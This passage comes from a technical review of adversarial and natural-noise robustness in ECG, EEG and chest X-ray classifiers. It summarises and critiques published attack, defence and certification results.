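The ECG studies mostly use L-infinity budgets, so an L2 certificate must be converted to compare with them. For a signal of n samples, an L2 radius of at least 0.01 × √n covers an L-infinity budget of 0.01. For signals that peak at 1, the table gives the noise that smoothing would need to reach that radius. The third column assumes p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. The last column is close to a best case, in which 100,000 noisy copies all get the same diagnosis and the certificate has 99.9% confidence.

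| Input | L2 norm to cover | σ at 99% agreement | σ at full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MIT-BIH beat (187 numbers) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 30 seconds of PhysioNet/CinC 2017 (9,000) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Six seconds of CPSC2018, eight leads (24,000) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| PTB-XL at 500 samples per second (60,000) | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Full CPSC2018 input, eight leads (270,336) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

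For the full CPSC2018 input, the noise would have to be larger than the tallest peak in the recording. This is partly because an L2 radius of 5.2 also includes perturbations outside the L-infinity budget, such as a single spike five times the height of the QRS complex. An L2 radius of 0.5 on this input guarantees robustness only to L-infinity perturbations of up to about 0.001.

Diagnosis might still be possible with such noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise per pixel, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the noise averages out. An ECG recorded at 500 samples per second is redundant in the same way, and the heartbeat also repeats. The noise would obscure small features such as the P wave first.

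None of the ECG results reported so far is certified. Even the score for randomised smoothing in *CPR* was measured under an SAP attack. Single beats look like the easiest place to start certifying, because Ma and Liang's undefended convolutional network kept 92% accuracy on MIT-BIH beats with uniform random noise of up to 0.1. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, close to the 0.06 in the table. Training on noisy beats would probably help further.

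A lower sampling rate would reduce the noise needed on longer recordings. At 100 samples per second, a PTB-XL recording has 12,000 numbers, and a σ between 0.29 and 0.47 would be enough. If the device reduces 500 samples per second to 100 by averaging each group of five neighbouring samples, changing each original sample by at most 0.01 changes each average by at most 0.01, so the certificate would also cover an attacker who alters the signal at the full rate.

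## Natural noise and data from other hospitals

A certificate at a budget of 0.01 would cover every disturbance up to that size, whether an attacker or a loose electrode caused it. But ordinary ECG noise is often much larger. Breathing, muscle tension and electrode movement can shift the trace by a sizeable fraction of a heartbeat's height, although nobody chooses these changes to fool a network. Researchers have to test the same networks on both kinds of change to find out whether resistance to small worst-case changes comes with resistance to large accidental ones.

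### White noise on single heartbeats

Ma and Liang added white noise to the test signals, using an independent random value between −ε and +ε for every sample, then classified the noisy signals with the networks they had attacked. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the convolutional MIT-BIH networks at each noise level, with accuracy under 100-PGD in the last column.

| Training | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | PGD at 0.1 |
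|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.83 | 93.18 | 91.96 | 85.94 | 74.31 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 91.17 | 91.10 | 91.10 | 90.74 | 89.17 | 64.74 |
| Adversarial, at 0.2 | 91.91 | 86.30 | 85.69 | 85.37 | 85.11 | 45.75 |
| Adversarial, at 0.3 | 93.23 | 92.40 | 89.83 | 82.12 | 81.47 | 13.48 |
| Jacobian, λ = 0.7 | 88.53 | 88.12 | 87.79 | 86.81 | 85.68 | 50.11 |
| NSR, β = 0.3 | 93.33 | 92.47 | 91.08 | 84.64 | 72.47 | 72.36 |

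At a size of 0.1, white noise lowers the standard network's accuracy by less than two points, while PGD makes it misclassify every beat. A large gap is expected because random changes mostly cancel. Of the six networks, the standard one is the most accurate under white noise up to 0.1 and the least accurate under PGD.

The networks' accuracy ranking changes at higher noise levels. At 0.3, the network with adversarial training at 0.1 keeps 89% accuracy, compared with 74% for the standard network. The NSR network, which did best under PGD, has the lowest accuracy. For single beats, the ranking under attack therefore poorly predicts the ranking under white noise.

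### White noise on whole recordings

The CPSC2018 results look quite different. The last column gives PGD accuracy at 0.01, where the standard network already misclassifies almost every recording.

| Training | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | PGD at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.56 | 75.11 | 69.33 | 63.33 | 56.67 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial, at 0.01 | 82.67 | 80.22 | 77.33 | 74.44 | 70.00 | 63.56 |
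| Adversarial, at 0.05 | 73.11 | 58.67 | 56.67 | 55.78 | 55.56 | 57.33 |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 62.89 | 48.89 | 46.89 | 42.44 | 42.67 | 50.67 |
| Jacobian, λ = 24 | 82.22 | 80.93 | 80.45 | 78.34 | 76.68 | 67.33 |
| NSR, β = 1.0 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 82.44 | 80.89 | 78.22 | 67.33 |

(The Jacobian figures under white noise are probably F1 scores. They match the row in the F1 table exactly and do not correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of 450. The two measures differ by less than a point for this network on clean data.)

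The slope penalties help against both threats here. White noise of 0.1 lowers the NSR network's accuracy by one percentage point and the standard network's by ten. Mild adversarial training also improves accuracy under noise, but strong adversarial training reduces it. Under white noise of 0.1, the network adversarially trained at 0.1 classifies only 46.89% of the recordings correctly, compared with 69.33% for the standard network. Its poor accuracy on clean recordings explains only part of this gap, because the noise also lowers its accuracy by 16 points.

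That result is strange because the network was trained to withstand any change of up to 0.1, which includes white noise of that size. Ma and Liang suggest that adversarial training may protect a network only against the type of noise used in training. Their tables show that these networks did better under white noise than under PGD of the same size, although they write the opposite. At 0.1, the network trained at 0.1 scored 46.89% under white noise and 32.00% under PGD.

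This network's accuracy falls 14 points between clean recordings and noise of 0.05, then only 6 more by 0.3. The network trained at 0.05 shows much the same pattern, as does the MIT-BIH network trained at 0.2, whose accuracy falls from 92% at a noise level of 0.03 to 86% at 0.05 and then hardly changes. This suggests that noise is not simply hiding the diagnosis, because if it were, accuracy should keep falling as noise increases.

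One possible explanation is that the networks learned to tell clean signals from attacked ones by their texture and to classify each kind differently, since half the training signals were clean and half were attacked. White noise would then make a network classify a clean recording as if it had been attacked, and adding more noise would change little. Nobody has tested this on these networks.

On single beats, however, adversarial training at 0.1 gave better resistance to heavy white noise than any other method. The difference may depend on whether the training worked. The two CPSC2018 networks that lost most under white noise also did worse under SAP than under PGD at a budget of 0.01, unlike the others, which suggests that they had learned to resist PGD's particular patterns. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, but consistent results across different attacks seem to predict noise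 resistance better than a high score under one attack.

### Recorded noise: an early test

White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it imitates muscle activity fairly well but breathing or a slipping electrode poorly. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) used recordings of real noise instead. They wrote that no study had yet directly examined how such noise affects deep networks that detect heart disease.

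They took 2,678 twelve-lead recordings labelled as AF, normal or ST depression, and filtered out the existing noise. They then added segments from half-hour recordings of baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole trace), electrode movement and motion artefact. The combined noise had a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 to 10 decibels, so its typical amplitude was about a third to just over half of the signal's.

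Venton and colleagues turned lead II into an image, either a scalogram or an attractor, and classified it with a network pretrained on photographs, retraining only the last layer. A scalogram shows how strong each frequency is over time. An attractor plots the signal against delayed copies of itself, which preserves the shape of the heartbeat but discards the heart rate. On clean data, the F1 score was 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors.

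| Trained on | Tested on | F1 loss, attractor | F1 loss, scalogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Baseline wander | under 0.04 | under 0.04 |
| Clean | Electrode movement, motion artefact or all three | up to 0.18 | about 0.1 |
| All three kinds of noise | Clean | under 0.05 | under 0.05 |

Training on noisy recordings therefore reduced performance on clean ones only slightly, while training only on clean recordings left the network vulnerable to noise. When trained and tested on the combined noise, the network had an F1 of 0.65 with attractors and 0.77 with scalograms. Venton and colleagues recommend including noise in training unless the developer knows how future recordings will be filtered. When a network trained on clean data was tested on noisy data, performance fell most on normal recordings, which could mean more false alarms in practice.

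The comparison between types of noise is less reliable. The researchers scaled the combined noise to the chosen ratio and applied the same factor to each component, so the three disturbances were not necessarily equally strong. Baseline wander was also unlikely to have much effect, because the attractor method cancels it and some recordings were shorter than 10 seconds.

Venton and colleagues also suggest that image transforms might protect against adversarial attacks, because an imperceptible change to the ECG would hardly alter the image, but they did not test this. An attacker can compute gradients through a scalogram as easily as through any other layer. In the attractor image, each pixel's value is the number of points that fall in it. This counting step has no useful gradients, so plain PGD could fail even if the classifier were fragile.

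### Drift, noise and missing leads in 2026

In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against simpler disturbances on three datasets. Their own model compresses each ECG into 32 numbers, divided into groups for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction. Most diagnoses depend on only one group. When they trained models themselves, they used no attacked or artificially noisy recordings.

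They first scaled every lead to a standard deviation of 1, then altered only the test recordings in one of three ways:

- Noise: independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Drift: a slow wave at 0.2 Hz with an amplitude of 1, the same in all leads.
- Missing leads: two of the twelve leads, chosen at random, set to zero.

These are the F1 scores on PTB-XL, in per cent, for six of the models. The masked autoencoder learned to fill in hidden parts of ECGs before it learned to diagnose them. ECGFounder and HeartLang are foundation models, which the researchers kept frozen and combined with a linear classifier.

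| Model | Clean | Noise | Drift | Missing leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 66.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |

Drift is by far the most damaging for most of the models. This fits Tiwari's finding that attacks below 5 Hz do the most harm, but the comparison with noise doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the drift's typical amplitude was 0.71, three and a half times that of the noise. The shared preparation includes a filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz, and Jia and colleagues added the drift after that stage. In a device, a working filter would remove this drift before it reached the network, but an attacker who alters the signal after the filter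 could still use it.

The filter may also explain why the models do so badly. In a linear classifier with weights w, raising the whole trace by a constant c shifts the total by

c · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A slow drift is close to a constant offset over one heartbeat. In the earlier example with 187 weights of size 0.05, an offset of 0.01 shifts the total by as little as 0.0005 if the positive and negative weights nearly balance. If all the weights have the same sign, the shift is 0.0935, as large as in the worst attack. If every training recording has been through the filter, training does little to keep the weights balanced, so the response to drift depends largely on chance.

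Drift also increased the variation between training runs. Across three runs of the residual network, the standard deviation of the F1 score was 0.4 points on clean PTB-XL recordings and 7.8 under drift. For another convolutional network, it was 0.1 and 10.3 points. Networks that score almost the same on clean data can therefore score very differently under drift, so a drift score from a single run is unreliable.

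Jia and colleagues attribute TRACE's robustness to its separate groups, which they think confine the damage to one part of the model. The scores only weakly support this explanation. TRACE leads under noise on PTB-XL mainly because it also leads on clean data. It loses 0.5 points to noise, about as much as the residual network, whereas the transformer and the masked autoencoder lose 0.1 or less. Under drift, TRACE loses 20 points and the masked autoencoder loses 10. The robustness comparison also leaves out a version of TRACE without the groups, which would test the explanation directly.

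Pretraining on a very large collection may help against drift, since ECGFounder, pretrained on more than ten million recordings, lost only 5 points on PTB-XL. But HeartLang, the other foundation model, did worst of all. ECGFounder was more sensitive to noise than most of the models, losing 7 points on the Georgia dataset and 8 on CPSC2018, so a model that resists one natural disturbance may not resist another. None of the three disturbances is a gradient attack, so the scores do not show how the same models would rank under PGD.

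### Moving to another hospital

Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes the patients, machines and labelling habits at once. *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* (Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro, 2024) examines whether adversarial training makes a network easier to adapt to such a change.

The researchers trained three residual networks to detect AF in PTB-XL, a German collection from 1989 to 1996. One had standard training. The other two trained on a mix of clean and attacked recordings, with attack budgets that rose to 0.01 or 0.05. They then continued training each network on 34,583 recordings from CODE-15%, a Brazilian telehealth dataset from 2010 to 2017, and tested it on other CODE-15% recordings. For comparison, they trained a fourth network from scratch on 311,196 CODE-15% recordings.

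They scored the networks by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a network finds true cases without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.02 because only 2% of the recordings show AF.

| First training | Further training on CODE-15% | AUPRC (middle half of resampled scores) |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, standard | None | 0.685 (0.675–0.700) |
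| PTB-XL, standard | 34,583 recordings | 0.685 (0.673–0.699) |
| PTB-XL, adversarial up to 0.01 | 34,583 recordings | 0.732 (0.721–0.746) |
| PTB-XL, adversarial up to 0.05 | 34,583 recordings | 0.684 (0.674–0.698) |

Mild adversarial training raised the transfer score by almost five points. Strong adversarial training did not change it, even though it made the network more robust to large attacks on PTB-XL than mild training did.

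Eriksson and colleagues also report that an adversarially trained network needed about half as much CODE-15% data to match the standard one. This was probably the network trained up to 0.01, the value in their graph's legend, although the value in the caption is 0.05.

The gain needs confirmation because each setting was trained only once. The ranges in the table come from resampling the test recordings, so they don't include variation between training runs. The network trained from scratch may also be a weak baseline. It had nine times as much Brazilian data as the others but did no better than the standard network first trained on German data, which suggests that it could have been trained better.

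The design does not test whether a robust network works at another hospital without further training, because all three PTB-XL networks were trained on tens of thousands of labelled recordings from the new source before the test. A hospital that buys a finished device would usually not do this training. Eriksson and colleagues caution that a network that is robust to attack is not necessarily robust to a change of data.

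### Children's ECGs with few labels

Small hospitals may also want to train their own model with very little data. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. Their network predicts from a child's ECG whether the left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, a sign of at least moderate weakness. They used 124,265 ECGs for training and 54,230 for testing, all from one large American children's hospital.

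Their method perturbs a compressed code of the ECG instead of the voltages, and only for the 30% of training ECGs about which the network is least certain. The stated limit on each number in the code is 0.5, but 20 steps of 0.001 can move it by at most 0.02 from its starting value. The limit therefore probably never took effect, and the perturbations were milder than it implies.

To imitate a small hospital, Yang and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the data. The standard network's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.88. With adversarial training on the same tenth, scores stayed within 0.03 of the full-data results at every threshold of pumping strength. Adversarial training on the full data brought little or no improvement.

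The gains were largest for patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs mostly show the device's rhythm. A tenth of the data contains only about 270 such recordings. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance) for this group at three thresholds of pumping strength.

| Training on a tenth of the data | 50% or less | 40% or less | 30% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial, voltages perturbed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
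| Adversarial, code perturbed, all ECGs | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial, code perturbed, uncertain ECGs only | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Perturbing the voltages alone gives roughly half the improvement or more. The full method adds 0.03 to 0.05, and the confidence intervals overlap at two of the three thresholds. Even the best scores in this group are modest.

All of these results come from internal testing. Yang and colleagues explain that privacy rules make children's ECGs from smaller hospitals hard to obtain. A random tenth of one hospital's records has the same mix of patients and machines as the rest, so it reproduces a small hospital's shortage of data but not the differences in its patients and machines. The study uses "robust" to mean accurate after training on few examples, and its scores come from unaltered test ECGs.

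In both this study and the Brazilian one, mild perturbations seem to help by acting as extra training data, which is most useful when real data are scarce. The same effect may explain the higher clean accuracy of the CPSC2018 networks trained with mild perturbations. A network can improve in this way and still not be hard to attack.

### When the two kinds of robustness go together

A defence that makes all of a network's slopes smaller should help against attacks, white noise and drift. The slope penalties tested on CPSC2018 come closest to this, with large gains under both PGD and white noise, but nobody has tested those networks under drift. On single beats, the standard network already withstood white noise up to 0.1, so a defence could not improve on it at those levels.

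Robustness to attacks and robustness to natural noise differ when a network learns the patterns of one attack, as the strongly trained CPSC2018 networks seem to have done. Accuracy under attack can also be much lower than accuracy under accidental changes of the same size. At a budget of 0.05 on Ma and Liang's scale, the NSR network on CPSC2018 scored 14.89% under PGD and 83.33% under white noise. Setting a lead to zero changes it by up to its full height, which is a budget of 1 on the same scale. Even at 0.1, none of Ma and Liang's CPSC2018 networks kept more than 32% accuracy under PGD, yet most of the models in *TRACE* lost fewer than 10 points on PTB-XL when two leads were missing.

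A change of hospital is even harder to express as a perturbation budget, because the patients change as well as the signal. No value of ε describes a population with more pacemakers or a clinic that labels borderline cases differently. Testing how a classifier handles these differences requires running it on recordings from the new hospital before any retraining.

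## Evidence from EEG and medical images

The attacks on ECG classifiers require only a network with gradients, so the same weaknesses should appear in other medical data. The closest comparison is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. EEG waves are usually tens of microvolts high, compared with about a millivolt for the QRS complex, and have no regular landmark like a heartbeat. Neurologists use the EEG mainly to diagnose epilepsy and detect seizures.

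### Attacks on a seizure detector

A seizure detector reads hours of EEG and marks the start and end of each seizure. Seizures take up so little of the recording that a detector that never raised an alarm would still have high accuracy. More useful scores are sensitivity (the share of seizures detected), precision (the share of alarms that are real) and the number of false alarms per day.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) introduced open-source software that draws robustness curves for seizure detectors from these scores. The paper demonstrated the software on one detector, SeizureTransformer, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer that relates each part of a recording to every other part. The detector outputs a seizure probability for each moment. The test recordings came from the Temple University Hospital seizure collection, from patients not included in the detector's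 training data. On the unaltered recordings, the detector found 195 of about 340 seizures and raised 16.7 false alarms a day.

The software applies FGSM and PGD in two directions, labelled "increase" and "decrease". The perturbation budgets have no unit because they apply to normalised EEG segments.

| Attack | Budget | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
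| None | – | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 16.7 |
| PGD, "decrease" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 247 |
| PGD, "decrease" | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 286 |
| PGD, "decrease" | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 268 |
| PGD, "increase" | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| PGD, "increase" | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 20.3 |
| PGD, "increase" | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 8.7 |
| FGSM, "increase" | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 23.5 |
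| FGSM, "increase" | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 192 |

Mohammadi and Zarei define "increase" as a push towards a seizure alarm and "decrease" as a push away from one, but the PGD results show the opposite. The two labels are probably swapped.

If so, the attack towards an alarm is severe even at the smallest budget, causing 247 false alarms a day, or about one every six minutes. Sensitivity rises to 98%, which on its own would look like an improvement. Early detections also come earlier, on average 161 seconds before the seizure instead of 109, presumably because an alarm is often already sounding when the seizure begins.

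The attack that suppresses alarms has less effect than the one that triggers false alarms, lowering sensitivity from 57% to 49% at a budget of 0.01. Hiding a seizure is probably harder because the attacker has to prevent detection for the seizure's whole length, whereas a false alarm requires fooling the classifier on only one short stretch of EEG at any point in the day.

The results at large budgets understate what an attacker could do. PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so the steps could move a sample by at most 0.1. The scores still change between budgets of 0.1 and 1.0, which suggests that the attack started from a random point within the budget. At a budget of 1.0, that random start would be much larger than the steps. If the normalised EEG has a standard deviation of 1, the start amounts to white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 decibels. A separate test with white noise at 5 decibels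 gave a sensitivity of 0.44 and 6.2 false alarms a day, close to the 0.39 and 8.7 under PGD at a budget of 1.0. PGD with longer steps would probably hide more seizures.

FGSM has the opposite problem. Its "increase" version slightly lowers sensitivity at 0.01 but causes many false alarms at 1.0, probably because one very large step overshoots.

Mohammadi and Zarei also ran the detector five times on recordings from 10 patients, each time with random units switched off, and counted the runs that voted for a seizure. For ordinary false alarms, 76% of the votes agreed with the alarm, compared with 3–5% for the false alarms that "decrease" PGD caused. However, the overall share of seizure votes stayed at about 3% while the alarms multiplied, so the five runs may have read the unattacked signal. If they did, a real device could not use their disagreement with the alarms to detect the attack.

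### Ordinary disturbances in the same detector

White noise as strong as the EEG reduces the detector's sensitivity to 0.36 and its false alarms to 1.5 a day. Staff would soon notice an attack that set off an alarm every few minutes, but they might mistake a lack of alarms during a noisy recording for a sign that the patient is well. Interference from the mains supply did no harm, and at the largest amplitude tested, F1 rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66.

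Some of the other results look too stable. Sixteen kinds of baseline drift gave identical scores to three decimal places, as did fifteen settings of low-frequency electrode noise. The detector's own filters might remove such slow changes, but that would not explain why four band-pass filters also left every score exactly at its original value. In the 10-patient runs, the same band-pass filters raised the share of seizure votes from 3% to between 6% and 12%. These disturbances may not have reached the detector in the full test.

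With two electrodes lost, either at the back of the head or at the sides, the detector made no detections and raised no alarms. In the 10-patient runs, however, electrode loss hardly changed the share of seizure votes, so the missing detections and alarms may be due to a fault in how the software handles missing electrodes. Mohammadi and Zarei advise treating extreme electrode loss as a configuration test for detectors that require a fixed layout.

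### Smaller networks are no safer

Two other studies from 2026 test attacks on brain-computer interfaces, which turn EEG into commands for a computer or a prosthesis. Both use recordings from nine people who imagined one of four movements, so guessing would score 25%. The networks are not diagnostic, and a person cannot identify the imagined movement by looking at the EEG. Their clean accuracy is also below 62%, which leaves many correct answers close to a decision boundary and easy to overturn. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to the robustness of a diagnostic classifier. The comparisons between versions of one network are more relevant, because portable medical devices also need small, efficient networks.

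Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether compressing two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, changes their robustness. Pruning removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights, starting with the smallest, and further training repaired some of the damage. Quantisation replaced 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, either after training or with extra training to adapt the network.

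They standardised the signals before attacking them, so a budget of 0.005 is roughly 0.5% of the signal's standard deviation. The budgets were 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. PGD took 20 steps from each of five random starts, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Version | Clean | PGD at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 |
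| EEGNet | 30% of weights removed | 57.47 | 23.06 |
| EEGNet | 50% of weights removed | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| EEGNet | 70% of weights removed | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.42 | 22.57 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, with extra training | 57.45 | 22.52 |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73 | 42.39 |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% of weights removed | 57.47 | 42.12 |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.60 | 42.08 |

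Compression made almost no difference to robustness as long as the network still worked. The EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed had the highest accuracy under attack and lost only two points, but its accuracy was already close to chance before the attack.

The choice of network mattered much more. ShallowConvNet kept almost 20 percentage points more accuracy than EEGNet under the same attack. Part of that gap could arise because ShallowConvNet's gradients are less useful to the attack, and Rehman and Shafique describe checking the number of PGD steps only for EEGNet. In their pilot test with a budget of 0.005, EEGNet's accuracy was 37.36% after 10, 20 and 50 steps, which is good evidence that 20 steps were enough for that network. (The pilot figure is not comparable with the 22.83% from the full test.) But Ma and Liang's adversarially trained ECG networks lost much of their apparent robustness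 between 20 and 100 steps.

FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD. On the full-precision EEGNet, the gap between the two attacks was 0.06 points at a budget of 0.001 and 0.93 points at 0.01, which is consistent with a loss that is nearly linear at small budgets.

Rounding a network's numbers can hide its gradients, so Rehman and Shafique also computed perturbations on the full-precision EEGNet and reused them against the 8-bit versions. The version converted after training had 22.78% accuracy under the reused perturbations and 22.57% under a direct attack. If the 8-bit gradients had been badly misleading, the reused perturbations should have done more damage than the direct ones, but the two did nearly the same damage.

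Reusing perturbations is also a practical risk, because someone with the original network could attack a device that runs a compressed copy. Rehman and Shafique measured how well perturbations transfer by dividing the accuracy lost to transferred perturbations by the accuracy lost to a direct attack. The ratio was 0.994 from the full-precision EEGNet to the 8-bit version converted after training, and 0.963 to the version with half its weights removed. For the pruned network, that works out at an accuracy of about 25% under the transferred attack, compared with 23.6% under a direct one. Pruning weakens the transferred attack for all nine people, but by too little to serve as a defence.

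Converted networks running on a small commercial processor made the same predictions as the simulated 8-bit networks on 95–98% of clean and attacked signals, so the vulnerability was not an artefact of the simulation.

### Certificates that guarantee very little

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) attacked EEGNet and two older methods without deep networks, using recordings from the same nine people. Common spatial patterns (CSP) forms weighted sums of the electrode signals whose power differs most between the imagined movements, and a linear classifier then picks the movement. The filter-bank version (FBCSP) computes these sums separately in eight frequency bands. PGD ran for 40 steps from each of two starting points. The accuracies given here are the clean scores minus the published drops in accuracy.

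| Method | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 53.7% | 48.5% | 33.7% | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| CSP | 58.6% | 52.1% | 45.3% | 25.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| FBCSP | 61.7% | 56.4% | 52.3% | 37.3% | 18.3% | 2.7% |

The older methods were about as fragile as EEGNet, and CSP was more fragile. Band power gave no protection here, even though it is a fairly coarse feature and Han and colleagues attributed people's robustness on ECGs to features of that kind. Band power is a sum over many samples, so an attacker can accumulate small changes in it more easily than in the interval between two heartbeats.

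Bindra does not state which norm limits the attack, but the results fit an L2 budget. In *AERIAL*, EEGNet lost 35 points of accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.005. Such a perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 0.79 on 4.5 seconds of 22-channel EEG, which contains 24,750 numbers. Bindra found losses of 42 points at a budget of 0.5 and 56 points at 1.0. Bindra's accuracies would be surprisingly high if the budgets of 0.05 and above were L-infinity limits on similarly scaled signals.

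The certificate in the title is a bound on how far a perturbation can move the network's outputs. A perturbation of size ε can move them by at most L × ε, where L is the product of the largest amplification in each layer. Bindra found that the observed movement stayed below this limit for all nine people at every budget, which is mathematically guaranteed.

As with CASLCNet's distance units, such a limit protects the answer only if the correct score leads by enough, which means more than about √2 × L × ε, where L is the limit and ε is the size of the perturbation. Multiplying the worst cases of all the layers gives a very large L, which usually overstates the network's sensitivity because a single signal rarely meets the worst case in every layer. If L were 100, a perturbation of 0.05 would require a lead of about 7. No signal had the required lead at any nonzero perturbation budget.

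The certificate therefore did not guarantee correct classification, and the attack did not invalidate it. At a budget of 0.25, EEGNet's robust accuracy is between zero and 34%. Bindra acknowledges that the bound is loose and that a tighter one might certify some signals. The practical warning is still sound, since a manufacturer could truthfully report that a network had passed this check even though an attack reduced its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

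### Noise and lost electrodes

Bindra also tested EEGNet under ordinary disturbances. At the highest severity, 0.5, white noise lowered accuracy by 31 points and electrode loss lowered it by 29, both more than the 26-point drop under PGD at a budget of 0.25. At a severity of 0.25, white noise lowered accuracy by 16 points and electrode loss lowered it by 24.

Noise and channel loss can therefore do as much damage as PGD, but only when they change the signal much more. If severity is the standard deviation of the noise, white noise at severity 0.5 on 24,750 numbers has an L2 norm of about 79, more than 300 times the PGD budget. Electrode loss is more worrying for everyday use, because a severity of 0.1, presumably about two of the 22 electrodes, already caused a 16-point drop.

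Noise in the high-beta band, the upper part of the range from about 13 to 30 Hz, caused the largest loss, 32 points, whereas Tiwari's ECG classifiers were most sensitive to slow changes. The difference makes sense because imagined movements alter EEG rhythms between roughly 8 and 30 Hz. A filter or defence designed for the frequencies where classifiers of one signal are most vulnerable may not suit another signal.

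### When the input is a picture

Some systems turn the EEG into an image before classifying it. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked epilepsy classifiers that use brain electrical activity maps (BEAMs), which show the power of each frequency band across the scalp. They computed a perturbation of the map, converted it back into a change in the EEG, and tested it on networks that distinguish seizures from other activity in children's recordings.

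An FGSM attack with a budget of 0.5, on maps with values up to 50, reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks from 92% to 12% or less. Two networks that also had a recurrent part, which processes the recording step by step, kept accuracies of 53% and 58%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 left all four networks at 79% or more. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 34% for the recurrent network that had kept 58% under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone overestimated that network's robustness.

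This older result is relevant to Venton and colleagues' suggestion that turning an ECG into an image might protect it. Converting an EEG to brain maps also has no usable gradient, but Yu and colleagues got around this by attacking the map directly. The conversion still limited the attack, because the altered EEGs changed only 1–3% of the answers of networks that read the raw signal. An attacker would also need a copy of the network, access to the stored EEG and enough time to alter it before it is analyzed.

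In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested three image networks on detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and on a task with several diseases. The table gives AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Task and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
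| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Several diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Several diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| Several diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The attack in the last column is new. A pretrained image generator rebuilds the X-ray, guided by a text code, and the attacker adjusts the code until the classifier makes a mistake. Like SAP on ECGs, this attack is designed to make changes that look natural.

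X-ray classifiers are clearly vulnerable, but the table is not a fair comparison of the attacks. Pal and colleagues do not report the budgets, and FGSM distorted the images far more than PGD did. Structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical, was 0.52 for FGSM, 0.81 for PGD, 0.85 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.91 for the diffusion attack. FGSM did more damage than PGD in three of the six rows, probably because it had a larger budget. The attacks on atelectasis may also have been weak, since an attack that reversed every answer would push AUROC towards zero.

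Adversarial training helped less than it did on ECGs. When 75% of the training images were attacked, AUROC under PGD rose from 0.50 to 0.60, far below the 0.80 on clean images. One likely reason is that Pal and colleagues, by their description, added pre-generated adversarial images to the training set, whereas Ma and Liang generated new attacks as the network changed.

### Dimension, scale and visibility

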